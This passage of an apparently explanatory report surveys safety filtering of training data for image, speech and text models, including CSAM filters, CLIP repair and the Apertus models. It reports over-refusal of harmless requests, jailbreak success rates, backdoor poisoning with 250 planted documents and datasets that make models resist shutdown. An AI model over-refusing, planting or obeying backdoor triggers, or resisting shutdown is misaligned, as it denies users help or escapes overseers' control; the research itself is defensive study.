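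*Rethinking Bottlenecks in Safety Fine-Tuning of Vision Language Models* (2025) created such cases for safety training and testing. It replaced explicit words in harmful questions with neutral ones, so the intent was clear only when the question appeared with two particular images. In the hardest cases, neither the text nor the images contained anything harmful. To find similar pairs in a pretraining corpus, a team would need a model that processes the image and text together, which takes more computing than running two small classifiers.

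Image generators can also produce harmful combinations that never appear in their training data, because they can combine concepts they learned separately. For this reason, the 2024 child-safety principles recommend that developers keep pictures of children apart from adult sexual content.

One way to keep a model from generating child sexual abuse material is to remove every picture of a child from its training data. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 ways of detecting such pictures. The best method found 94% of them in one dataset but also flagged 35% of the pictures of people that didn't show a child. In a full dataset where about 7% of the pictures showed children, it removed 27% of the data, or roughly three other pictures for each picture of a child. In a dataset of billions,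 the 6% of children's pictures it missed would amount to millions.

The researchers then trained image generators with and without the filter. They couldn't legally or ethically test for abuse imagery, so they used images of children wearing glasses as a harmless stand-in. They concluded that current filters give limited protection when users can only send prompts to a model, and none when users can download and retrain it. The filter also made the model worse at generating images of playgrounds and changed how it responded to "woman" and "mother".

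These results cover only one way to separate the two kinds of content, which is to remove pictures of children. A developer could instead remove adult sexual content, which most general-purpose models need less. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter out children because "sexually explicit" is harder to define, and they note that Stable Diffusion 2 could still produce explicit images even though its developers had filtered such images out of the training data.

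### A controlled test of image filtering

Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026), in *No Safe Dose*, trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator several times, changing only the training images. They gave each model 9,000 prompts meant to produce unsafe images, such as those showing violence, nudity or self-harm, and 1,000 ordinary prompts, then used a classifier to assess the results.

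| Unsafe share of the training images | Unsafe share of the generated images |
|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% |
| 1.2% (the original data) | 20.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% |

Almost all the unsafe images came from prompts designed to produce them. With ordinary prompts, about 1% of each model's images were unsafe, so filtering matters mainly when someone is trying to misuse the model. Filtering had no measurable effect on image quality.

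The share of unsafe images mattered more than their number. The original data contained 96,000 unsafe images among 7.9 million. Putting the same 96,000 into a set of 1 million raised unsafe output from 20.6% to 26.2%. Developers who can't find every unsafe image might therefore reduce the harm by adding safe ones, at least when the total amount of training stays the same.

Even the model trained without any images the filter had flagged as unsafe drew unsafe pictures for about one prompt in six. In case the filter had missed some, the team kept only images that four different classifiers all labeled safe, but the rate fell only to 13.6%. Most of the training images were AI-generated, and replacing them with filtered photographs from the web raised the rate to 23.1%. Friedrich and colleagues think the model assembles unsafe scenes from safe parts, much as Creţu and colleagues found with children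 and glasses.

In the text experiments described earlier, deleting harmful documents sometimes made models comply with more harmful requests. Deletion probably worked better here because this generator was never trained to refuse requests. It drew what the prompt asked for as well as it could, so the test measured ability more than willingness. The results by category fit this explanation. Deletion had the clearest effect on nudity and sexual content, where a model needs to know what something looks like, and no clear effect on hate, which often depends on context.

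The benefit also shrank after fine-tuning on a small set of attractive, entirely safe pictures. The cleanest model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. The models trained on more unsafe images got worse too and remained less safe than the cleanest one, but the gap narrowed. The team suspects that the fine-tuning made the models better at drawing realistic pictures of any kind.

It is unclear how far these results apply to vision-language models. No published experiment seems to have compared the safety of answers from models trained on filtered and unfiltered image-text data. Filtering could affect these models quite differently, because they can describe a dangerous object or read instructions from a photograph without being able to generate images.

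### Inheriting someone else's data

Developers of vision-language models usually start with a ready-made image encoder, a program that turns a picture into numbers that a language model can use. One of the best known comes from OpenAI's CLIP, which consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. OpenAI trained them to give similar numbers to matching pictures and captions, and different numbers to mismatched ones. LLaVA uses CLIP's image encoder, and an early version of Stable Diffusion uses its text encoder.

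A team that uses CLIP also inherits the effects of CLIP's training data, which OpenAI hasn't published. Even a carefully curated project can inherit the effects of outside data. Aubin and colleagues describe their image generator as trained exclusively on MONET, but it interprets prompts with Qwen3-4B, a language model already trained on other data. LAION also used CLIP to select training data, choosing pictures whose captions seemed to match.

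Friedrich and colleagues trained their image generator on the same images with three different text encoders to measure how much an inherited encoder can matter.

| Text encoder | Unsafe output, filtered images | Unsafe output, original images |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Gemma, the default | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Safe-CLIP, a version of CLIP with safety training | 9.6% | 13.0% |

Replacing the default encoder with Safe-CLIP reduced the generator's unsafe output more than removing the 1.2% of images that were unsafe, and doing both worked best. But a team has to choose its encoder before pretraining, because the rest of the model learns to work with that encoder's embeddings.

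### Repairing an encoder

Safe-CLIP repaired a finished encoder, CLIP, instead of training a new one on safer data. It fine-tuned CLIP on pairs of unsafe and safe examples so that the encoder would treat each unsafe example like its safe partner. Many of the pairs were poorly matched. In one, the unsafe caption described a gun on a table next to a child, and the safe caption described a cake on a table next to fruit. The fine-tuning also cut CLIP's average accuracy from 74.3% to 52.2% on 11 tests of recognizing ordinary pictures.

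Yousaf, Fioresi and colleagues (2025), in *SafeR-CLIP*, tried to make smaller changes. For each unsafe caption, they searched the training set for the safe caption closest in meaning. For the gun and the child, it was a caption about a kid sitting at a table with some food. One of the penalties they used to train the image encoder is

penalty = log(1 + exp(*s*ᵤ − *s*ₛ))

where *s*ᵤ is the unsafe picture's similarity to its original caption and *s*ₛ is its similarity to the safe one. If these are 0.30 and 0.20, the penalty is 0.74. If training reverses them, it falls to 0.64. The encoder thus learns to match the picture with the safe caption instead of the accurate one.

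The table compares the encoders on ordinary pictures, on LLaVA's captions for nude images, and on the images Stable Diffusion generates from prompts that tend to produce unsafe ones.

| Encoder | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Unsafe captions from LLaVA | Unsafe images from Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.3% | 75.5% | 37.1% |
| Fine-tuned on safe pairs only | 67.3% | 66.8% | 34.4% |
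| Safe-CLIP | 52.2% | 31.5% | 16.1% |
| SafeR-CLIP | 60.2% | 25.4% | 16.0% |

SafeR-CLIP is about as safe as Safe-CLIP or safer, and it recovers 8 of the 22 points of accuracy that Safe-CLIP lost, leaving it 14 points below the original model. Fine-tuning on the safe pairs alone lowered accuracy by 7 points, so about half of the remaining loss may come from further training on a small dataset rather than from the safety method.

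Yousaf and colleagues also tested a CLIP model trained from scratch on DataComp-1B, a public dataset whose makers had filtered out explicit images. When matching unsafe pictures to text, the original CLIP retrieved an unsafe text 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the set of pictures. The model trained on filtered data did so 82% to 88% of the time, and SafeR-CLIP 3% to 19%. This wasn't a controlled comparison of filtering, since the training datasets of the original CLIP and the DataComp-1B model also differed in other ways.

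I wouldn't conclude from this test that repair is much better than curation. An encoder that matches an unsafe picture with an unsafe text may simply have recognized what the picture shows. A blind person who relies on a model to describe a room needs it to do that. If a gun is on the table next to a child, a description that mentions only the child and some food is dangerous.

The main advantage of repair is that it takes less data and computation. SafeR-CLIP needed about 169,000 sets of examples, whereas curation requires filtering a huge dataset and then training a new encoder. LAION's own cleanup suggests that at least the filtering step is feasible at LAION-5B's scale, although Yousaf and colleagues call it computationally infeasible.

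### Sound and video

The simplest way to filter speech is to transcribe it and filter the text, but a transcript leaves out tone of voice. For *MuTox*, listeners labeled 20,000 short clips in English, 20,000 in Spanish and about 4,000 in each of 28 other languages. They marked toxic words as well as aggressive tones, raised voices and veiled threats, such as a remark that it would be a shame if something happened to someone's family.

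The project trained a classifier that can work from a recording or a transcript. In English, it ranked a toxic clip above a harmless one 63% of the time from the recording and 75% of the time from the transcript. This doesn't show that tone is unimportant, because the team had used text classifiers to choose which clips the listeners would label. A threat made in harmless words therefore had little chance of getting into the dataset.

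*MuTox* has other gaps that matter for filtering a speech corpus. The clips last 2 to 8 seconds, which is too short to capture someone gradually winning a child's trust. Some languages have as few as 38 toxic clips in the test set, so the results for those languages are uncertain. The labels don't cover privacy, although a voice can identify a person who never gives a name.

Video greatly increases the amount of data to check. LAION's *News & releases* announces an open dataset with 13 million hours of it. At one frame per second, a filter would have to check 47 billion images, eight times as many as in LAION-5B. This would take one processor about 250 years at 0.17 seconds per image, the speed of the child detector that Creţu and colleagues used. A team could spread the work over many processors or check fewer frames, but a filter that skips frames can miss a short scene. Even a filter that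 checks every frame can miss a harm that depends on the order of events or on what someone is saying at the time.

No one seems to have published a version of Friedrich and colleagues' image experiment for sound or video. A small one for speech should be possible now. A team could filter a speech corpus with the MuTox classifier, train one model on the filtered corpus and another on the original, and compare their responses to prompts meant to provoke toxic output.

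## How far do developers practice it today?

The best-documented projects set requirements for their pretraining data in advance, but these requirements mostly cover copyright, consent and privacy. The projects do less about harmful content, especially in smaller languages and in images and sound. The largest commercial developers briefly mention safety filters but don't report how much data the filters removed or whether filtering helped.

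The Apertus family is the most useful case to examine closely because it combines many languages with images and sound, and its team publishes its code, its toxicity classifiers and a list of every dataset. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released version 1.0 in September 2025 and version 1.5 in October 2026.

### What the Apertus team required

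Apertus version 1.0 handled only text, in 1,811 languages. *Apertus v1 Technical Report* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules for its data, and Xu and colleagues applied these rules to version 1.5 as far as they could.

| Requirement | Text | Images and sound |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Openly available, with a license review | The same |
| Opt-outs | Applied to past crawls as well as new ones | Applied only where a dataset kept the page address |
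| Personal data | A few easily recognized kinds replaced | Left to the datasets' publishers |
| Toxic content | Top-scoring 5% of documents removed in nine languages | Left to the datasets' publishers |
| Memorization | A training loss that skips some tokens | The same loss, while the model learns to predict images and sound |
| Dangerous knowledge | None listed | None listed |

In the license review for version 1.5, the team approved individual sources or records within some medical and satellite collections instead of relying on each collection's overall license, because these collections combine material from many places. It excluded anything limited to research or noncommercial use. A new text source also had to raise the benchmark scores of a small trial model. The team listed no safety test among these conditions.

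Website owners use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers what they may copy. Dataset builders who respect the file usually check it only when they crawl, so a page copied in 2015 stays in use even if its owner has since objected. The Apertus team downloaded the robots.txt files available in January 2025 for the million English and the million non-English domains that contributed the most text. If a file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted that site's pages from every crawl back to 2013. It kept sites that had no available file. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

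For version 1.5, the team again applied new objections to old crawls, but it couldn't undo what version 1.0 had already learned from those pages.

The method for removing personal data is cruder. The pipeline uses text patterns to find email addresses, IP addresses (which identify computers on the internet) and international bank account numbers, and replaces each with a marker. These are easy to recognize in any language, but the patterns don't cover names, street addresses or phone numbers. In the example of the clinic in Kano, this step would leave the girl's name and her father's number in the text. The team skipped the step for mathematics and code, where the patterns often match text that isn't personal data.

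To limit memorization, the team changed the training objective to the Goldfish loss, which leaves about one in 50 tokens out of what the model learns to predict (about 0.3 trillion of the 15 trillion in version 1.0). It leaves out the same tokens each time a passage appears, so the model can't learn them from a second copy. To recite the passage, the model has to guess those tokens. A passage of 500 tokens has about ten of them. If the model guessed each one correctly half the time, it would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of reciting the whole passage.

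Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested this by planting passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free electronic books, in the training data and repeating some of them up to 128 times. They report that the loss prevented word-for-word recall even then. Short items get less protection, since a phone number that takes up five tokens has about a 90% chance of containing no gap. The loss also doesn't stop a model from learning a dangerous fact and restating it in other words.

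### Nine languages out of 1,811

The toxicity classifiers cover English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. The team trained most of them on labeled passages from the project that produced Celadon, and added Chinese comments labeled for sexuality-related toxicity. The Celadon passages come mainly from old books and newspapers, so the classifiers may be less accurate on modern web pages.

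In each language, the team removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores, however much of the text was toxic. If 1% of the documents are toxic, even a perfect classifier would have to remove four harmless documents for every toxic one. If 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents stay. *Towards Safer Pretraining* found that 2.1% to 4.1% of the content in several corpora was toxic, so a 5% quota looks reasonable for typical web text, but some languages may be far from that range.

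The filter also had large exemptions. The team didn't apply it to mathematics, code, or two English collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, because it considered them already filtered by topic or educational value. FineWeb-Edu supplied the English web text for the first 5 trillion tokens of the larger model's training and the first 7 trillion of the smaller one's, so the English toxicity filter wasn't used during that time. If the exemption still held for version 1.5, it covered the 47.5% of text in the first two stages that came from DCLM-Edu.

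An educational filter probably removes most abuse, since insults rarely have much educational value. It is poor at removing dangerous knowledge, because a clear explanation of how a toxin works can be excellent educational material.

Version 1.0 had no toxicity filter for languages outside the 20 with the most text, because the amount of text drops off quickly beyond those and the team didn't want to lose more. This is defensible, since a weak filter can remove many harmless documents for each harmful one. But for version 1.5, the team expanded its quality filter from 20 languages to 100 by training a single classifier on all of them, while keeping the toxicity filters from version 1.0. A joint toxicity classifier might also work, though someone would have to label samples in the new languages to check it.

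### Images and sound

The rules about sources and licenses carried over well to images and sound, but the rules about content mostly didn't. With opt-outs, for example, the team had to decide how to treat sites whose wishes it didn't know.

The team excluded only sites known to have opted out from MINT-1T, a collection of web documents with images, which removed about 2% of the data. A stricter rule, keeping only sites in the team's database of robots.txt files, would have removed about 96%. The team had used the same exclusion rule for text, but for MINT-1T it had to rely much more on treating the lack of a known opt-out as permission.

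Only about 4% of the collection comes from sites in the database. If the excluded 2% belongs to that group, up to half of the material with a known status came from owners who had objected. Owners of the unchecked sites may object less often, since the database covers the domains with the most text, and large publishers have more reason to block AI crawlers. Still, the 2% loss reflects only the objections the team could identify, and the true number may be much higher. The strict rule would have respected them all, but left too little data to be useful. Downloading the missing robots.txt files would be a better solution, at least for the sites that contribute the most images.

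The team otherwise relied on the content filtering done by each dataset's publisher. That filtering varies a lot, from MONET's layered checks to that of the original LAION-5B, which needed the Re-LAION cleanup. In at least one case in post-training, the team did filter content itself. It had a model rewrite the descriptions in two meme collections and dropped the examples the model flagged as unsafe.

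The project does block some downloads, but to protect the supercomputing center's internet access. Many image datasets are lists of links, so the team had to fetch pictures from a huge number of websites through the center's shared connection. Some of the sites were on security blacklists. After the team repeatedly tried to reach them, internet providers blacklisted one of the center's addresses, which could have cut off unrelated scientific projects. The team paused the downloads and built a proxy that checks every request against public lists of malicious sites. In its first production run, the proxy rejected fewer than 0.01% of downloads.

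Xu and colleagues say that this is not a comprehensive scan for sexual or violent content. A site can be free of malware and still host abuse images. The stakes are lower than for an image generator, because Apertus can interpret images and sound but can't produce them.

### How much safety was left to post-training

Only about 16,000 of the 3.7 million examples in supervised fine-tuning, or 0.4%, were refusals or similar safety examples. For safety, the team relied mainly on the later stages, which include preference training and, for the smaller model, a short final stage based on the Apertus charter, a published statement of the models' principles. In that final stage, the model answers a prompt, and a second model suggests how the answer could follow the charter more closely. Training then makes the model more likely to write the answer it would have favored after reading the suggestions.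 The final stage used 8,354 prompts and took two hours.

The table compares each model after supervised fine-tuning with its released version. ToxiGen tests how a model handles toxic statements about minorities, and higher scores are better. OR-Bench measures refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. WMDP here covers hazardous knowledge in general, not only biology.

| Test | 8B, fine-tuned | 8B, released | 70B, fine-tuned | 70B, released |
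|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 53.8% | 81.7% | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with the charter | 33.4% | 66.7% | 41.7% | 72.2% |
| Refusals on OR-Bench's hardest requests | 3.6% | 81.5% | 2.9% | 67.6% |
| WMDP | 51.7% | 53.4% | 54.6% | 56.9% |

These later stages changed behavior a great deal but hazardous knowledge very little, as the earlier comparison of post-training and pretraining would suggest. They also made the models refuse far too often. Some of the OR-Bench requests arguably deserve a refusal, so Xu and colleagues treat the OR-Bench figures as a trend rather than true rates of over-refusal. In the tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, the released 8B model refused about a quarter of harmless requests.

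Even so, the models are fairly easy to manipulate. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the 8B model complied with 1.3% of direct requests but 31.5% of requests reworded to get around its refusals. Its overall rate was 26.5%, down from 35.2% for version 1.0. The 70B model improved less, from 31.9% to 29.1%. Qwen3.5 9B, a Chinese open model about the size of the smaller Apertus, complied with only 1.6%.

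The new version does worse on a test that gives models the beginnings of texts in many languages to continue. Toxic continuations rose from 4.7% to 7.9% for the 8B model and from 3.7% to 7.0% for the 70B model. Xu and colleagues fairly call toxicity low throughout, but these are large relative increases. None of these results isolates the effect of the data filters, because the two versions differ in many other ways.

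Images are another weak point. On MM-SafetyBench, which pairs harmful requests with pictures, attacks succeeded 38.0% of the time against the 8B Apertus model and 28.5% against the 70B. The rates were 18.0% to 25.1% for three comparable open models and 52.1% for a fourth. The Apertus team used only text in preference training and the charter stage, so for images it relied on other people's filtering in pretraining and on refusals learned mainly from text.

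The project tests its models more carefully than it filters its data. Because anyone can retrain an open model to stop refusing, the team also tested versions of each candidate with the refusals disabled, and gave outside evaluators access to them. A serious finding about weapons or child sexual abuse could have blocked the release. Xu and colleagues conclude that the main protection against malicious use is the models' limited ability rather than their safety training. That protection will weaken as the models improve, and each size already scored about 2 points higher on WMDP than its predecessor.

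An unexpected flaw in version 1.5 suggests that traits can spread through training text unnoticed. The model sometimes claims that another company created it, mostly in lower-resource languages. Version 1.0 didn't do this. The team found no other company's identity in the post-training data. It suspects that the false claims come from text written by other models, either on the web or in the openly released reasoning examples it had used.

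### Legal data and safe data

Much of the Apertus team's early work concerned its right to use the data. Two other open projects help show how that question differs from safety. Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, contains about 2 trillion tokens of text that is either out of copyright or available under a permissive license. Old books and newspapers are legally convenient, but many are openly racist, and checking copyright doesn't filter out racist text, so the project needed Celadon.

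MixtureVitae, a 2025 corpus, combines public-domain and permissively licensed text with sources its developers consider legally low-risk, such as government documents. They screened for safety as well as for licenses, which is the right approach because a document can pass one check and fail the other.

Legal screening can even favor dangerous knowledge. Many scientific papers on pathogens pass because their licenses allow anyone to reuse them, while a newspaper's gardening column may be excluded because the newspaper has opted out of crawling. However, a team that keeps records of each document's source for copyright reasons can also use them to remove a source that turns out to be harmful.

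### What other developers disclose

Leading companies say much less. OpenAI gave one of the more specific accounts in August 2025, in the model card for its open-weight gpt-oss models. It said it had reused filters built for GPT-4o to remove harmful content from the pretraining data, especially hazardous biological knowledge. In the GPT-5 system card, published the same month, it described using safety classifiers to help keep out harmful or sensitive material, including sexual content involving minors.

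Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 mentions safety filtering in the same sentence as deduplication and quality filtering. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, also from 2025, refers to deduplication and classification. None of these documents reports how much text the filters removed, what share of harmful text they caught, or how the model compares with one trained on unfiltered data. Anthropic has published such results, including the 33% reduction described earlier, but for a research model. Amazon disclosed a rare figure from a company's actual training data, its count of about a million possible abuse images, in a reply to a senator.

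Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of blocked terms could help people get around a filter or find the material it removed. But publishing the total amount removed, or a filter's recall in each language, would carry much less risk.

*Beam Model Technical Report* shows that developers can provide this kind of detail when they want to. The company Reflection released Beam in November 2026 as an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, pretrained on 23.8 trillion tokens. The report gives exact figures for quality filtering. Reflection started with 111.0 trillion tokens of English web text, which deduplication reduced to 52.7 trillion, simple rules to 19.5 trillion, and quality classifiers to 9.7 trillion.

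Reflection measured how well it detects blank pages among those scanned from PDFs, and reports a precision of 98.2% and a recall of 96.5%. By contrast, it describes its pretraining safety filters in a single paragraph, with no amounts, no measured effect and no accuracy figures, including for detecting pornography.

Reflection's quality filtering may also have affected safety. The company found that commonly used filtering rules would have deleted 80% to 88% of its technical web text, so it wrote separate rules to keep that text. Science and engineering ended up as 23.9% of the training tokens. This helps a model meant for technical work, but such text is also the most likely to contain dangerous knowledge, and the company put off filtering for specific harms until future models.

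Reflection put far more effort into post-training. It trained a separate safety model on harmful requests, attacks, and harmless requests that look harmful, then merged that model's behavior into Beam. In the company's own tests, Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests and complied with 81.5% of harmless ones.

The company rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It defines "Limited" to mean that Beam doesn't materially add to the threat from comparable open-weight models. This reasoning makes sense for a single release, since filtering Beam's data would withhold little from someone who can download a similar model. But if every developer reasons this way, none has much reason to filter first, which is a good argument for the shared filters that the Singapore Consensus recommends.

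### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. The requirement took effect for new models in August 2025. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025.

The template has three parts. In the first, the developer identifies itself and the model, and gives the types of data and the approximate amount of each. In the second, it lists its sources, including major public datasets, licensed data, user data and synthetic data. For web crawls, it must name the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, or fewer if it is a small company. In the third, it describes how it respected copyright opt-outs and what it did to avoid or remove content illegal in the EU.

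The last item covers part of safety filtering. A developer has to say in general terms whether it used, for example, blocklists, keywords or classifiers against illegal material such as CSAM. It doesn't have to say how much it removed or how well the method worked. The requirement doesn't cover legal content, even when it is harmful, so it leaves out most toxic language and nearly all scientific papers. A developer could therefore complete the template without revealing whether it had filtered out anything about biological weapons. These limits reflect the summary's main purpose of helping copyright holders and others enforce their rights.

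The EU's voluntary code of practice goes further for the most capable models and lists filtering training data among the possible safety measures. But developers report on those measures mainly to the EU's AI Office, and the public may see only a summary.

The Apertus team published a summary based on the template and a separate document on the code's transparency and copyright rules, but didn't claim that either satisfies a legal obligation. The details that matter most for safety, such as the nine languages and the missing scan of images, are in the team's technical reports, and the template doesn't require them.

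## What makes it hard to do at the scale of trillions of tokens?

A well-designed safety filter adds only a percent or two to the cost of training, so computing cost, the usual objection to filtering a huge corpus, is probably the easiest to answer. The harder problems are that even a good filter makes mistakes across billions of documents, and that it takes a long time to learn whether those mistakes mattered. Developers also have to agree on what counts as harmful and who should pay to remove it.

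### What filtering costs

To process a token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its parameters. A classifier that only reads text therefore needs about two operations per parameter per token. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter. By convention, researchers count this as twice the work of reading, as *DAiSy* (2026) does, so training takes about 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token. The cost of filtering relative to training is then

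ratio = (2 × classifier parameters × tokens read) ÷ (6 × model parameters × tokens trained)

For a judge with 7 billion parameters and a model with 8 billion, this gives 14 ÷ 48, or 29%, if both process the same number of tokens. The table applies the formula to filters that use less compute and to a larger model.

| Filter | Added cost, 8-billion model | Added cost, 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|
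| 7-billion judge reads everything | 29% | 3.3% |
| 0.4-billion classifier reads everything | 1.7% | 0.19% |
| 0.4-billion classifier reads a tenth | 0.17% | 0.02% |

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts only these active parameters, so a model with 100 billion parameters that uses 8 billion per token belongs in the first column.

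The number of tokens classified rarely equals the number trained on. Reflection, for example, started with 111 trillion tokens of English web text and kept 9.7 trillion. If it had run a 0.4-billion-parameter classifier on all 111 trillion and trained an 8-billion-parameter model on what remained, the classifier would have added about 19% to the training compute, compared with 1.7% if the two counts were equal. Running the safety filter after deduplication and quality filtering avoids most of this extra compute.

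The formula also omits the cost of preparing the classifier, generating any explanations the judge writes, and paying people to label examples. These costs can exceed that of reading the corpus. In *Deep Ignorance*, the filter that used the most compute added 0.83% to training compute, and reading documents accounted for less than a third of that. O'Brien and colleagues left out work on ordinary processors, such as matching the word list, because it adds so little.

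Small classifiers can work surprisingly well when trained for the task. Rathi and Radford combined two 61-million-parameter models, one reading forward and the other backward, to identify medical words in web pages. The pair reached an F1 of 0.88, while a general-purpose model more than three times their combined size scored 0.81. Teams can also spread the computation over many models, since a dataset needs scoring only once, as *CoLoR-Filter* (2024) points out.

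The design that takes the least compute is a word list followed by a classifier. The classifier runs only on documents the word list flags, so it can't catch the ones the list misses.

### Small error rates, large numbers

Marin's corpus had about 16.4 billion documents after deduplication, by Held's figures. The table shows how many harmful documents a very good filter would miss in a corpus of that size.

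| Harmful share | Harmful documents | Left at 99% recall | Left at 99.9% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 164 million | 1.64 million | 164,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16.4 million | 164,000 | 16,400 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 164,000 | 1,640 | 164 |

A team would also struggle to confirm that its filter had 99% recall. If one document in 100,000 is harmful, a random sample of a million contains about ten harmful ones, which is too few to tell 99% recall from 90%. Developers therefore measure recall on test sets with many more harmful examples, and a filter may do worse on real web data. The problem is greater in the many languages that have weaker classifiers.

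Most of the harmful documents that filters miss probably do little damage. If 164,000 out of 16.4 billion training documents contain insults, that is one in 100,000. But a small number of documents can matter if someone designed them to change the model, an attack called data poisoning.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in the training data that taught the models to write gibberish when a certain phrase appeared and to write normally otherwise. At every model size, 250 documents were enough, although the largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred documents were not enough. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

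Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the corpus, such as 0.1%. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that would have meant planting about 600 times as much text. If the number of documents an attacker needs stays constant as the corpus grows, a larger corpus offers little extra protection and gives the attacker more places to plant them.

This seems to conflict with the earlier experiment on image generators, in which the share of unsafe training images mattered more than their number. A likely explanation is that the trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so clean text has no examples to counteract what the model learns from the planted documents. Safe pictures can counteract unsafe ones because both show people and ordinary scenes. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor guide to how many insults or violent stories can safely remain in the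 training data.

Later training can also weaken a planted behavior. Souly and colleagues found that more pretraining on clean data slowly weakened it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) studied models that act as agents. When poisoned text made up 0.01% of the corpus or less, the planted behavior appeared on at most 1.4% of prompts after post-training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested planted text that favored one named entity over another. After instruction training, a model with 65 million parameters retained about 40% of the effect, while one with 1.3 billion retained less than 15%. These results are reassuring about subtle influence, but developers can't count on post-training to remove a behavior they don't know to look for.

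For ordinary harmful text, the simplest remedy is to lower the filter's threshold and accept that it will delete more harmless text. In the cooldown, O'Brien and colleagues flagged any document with a chunk that their classifier scored above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier could filter effectively this way, given enough pretraining compute.

Developers can also work against the effect of documents that the filter misses, which stay in the training data. Glarou and Jaggi's suppression method does this during training by making the model less likely to produce text on an unwanted subject. The method needs only clear examples of the subject, so they used the highest-scoring 5% of the corpus for suppression, whereas the filter removed 20%.

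Neither remedy reliably catches planted text, which doesn't have to look harmful. To catch it, a team needs to know where its documents came from and to test the finished model.

### Waiting for results

A team can count the documents it removed within a day, but it has to train a model to learn what effect the removal had. Each 6.9-billion-parameter model in *Deep Ignorance* took about five days to train on 128 high-end processors, and the compute contract for all the project's pretraining runs cost $476,000. A commercial developer would have to wait longer and pay far more to compare two policies at full size.

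Developers therefore test their choices on small models first, as Marin did with its thousand trial runs. Those runs predicted benchmark scores, not safety, and small trials can mislead even about general quality. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of the same web corpus. The version that gave better results at one learning rate gave worse results at a slightly higher one.

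The team explains this with an approximation for a single training step:

change in test loss ≈ −*η* × *A* + ½ × *η*² × *B*

Here *η* is the learning rate, *A* measures how well the training data push the model in a helpful direction, and *B* measures the harm from overshooting. Suppose one dataset has *A* = 1 and *B* = 10, and another has *A* = 0.8 and *B* = 4. The first lowers the loss more at a learning rate of 0.01 (0.0095 against 0.0078), but the second lowers it more at 0.1 (0.06 against 0.05).

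Running the small trials at a tiny learning rate fixes this, because the second term almost disappears. With this change, the ranking of 23 ways of preparing data on the small model closely matched their ranking on a carefully tuned 1-billion-parameter model, with a correlation above 0.95. But the rankings were based on how well the models predicted text, and a small model may be too weak to show a safety effect at any learning rate. Rathi and Radford had to use their largest models, with 1.8 billion parameters, to see whether filtering changed scores on medical exams.

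Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give another reason for caution. They corrupted part of the training data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

damage ≈ *C* × (corrupted share)*ᵃ*

Cutting the corrupted share to a tenth reduces the damage a hundredfold if *a* is 2, but only tenfold if *a* is 1. Both *C* and *a* changed with the size of the model and the length of training, so a team that measured them on a small model could misjudge how clean a larger model's data need to be. The experiment concerned general quality, and nobody seems to know whether safety follows a similar law.

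### Predicting side effects before training

Researchers have begun trying to predict how a dataset will change a model's behavior without training on it. In *From Data to Behavior* (2026), Wang, Xu and colleagues ran a model on candidate fine-tuning examples and averaged its internal states. To imitate the effect of training, they then added this average to the model's states while it answered test questions. This took roughly a fifth as much processor time as fine-tuning.

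The team tested it on datasets that, like those in the subliminal learning experiments, encourage a preference without any visible hint of it. Keyword searches and a GPT-4o judge found nothing. The table shows how often one model named each favorite.

| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
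| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method's predictions were close for pandas and the United Kingdom, but it greatly underestimated the change for Reagan and predicted the wrong direction for New York. It is a useful warning signal at best. Every example in these datasets carried the hidden preference, whereas developers have mixed datasets, which the team left for later work.

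In a larger test, *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, November 2026) used automated searches to build 6,575 small fine-tuning datasets. Most look fairly ordinary, but each changes a model's behavior in at least one of eight ways, such as making it resist shutdown or act distressed. Twenty-one machine learning researchers examined a selection and tried to name a behavior that each dataset would cause. They succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model, succeeded 86% of the time.

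Guessing did so well because many datasets caused several behaviors. The model also benefited from often answering "resisting shutdown", which two-thirds of the test datasets caused. When only the behavior each dataset was built to produce counted as correct, the researchers scored 21%, the model 57%, and guessing 12.5%. The model did much better than the researchers on both measures, so having a strong model review a dataset is probably the best check available now before training.

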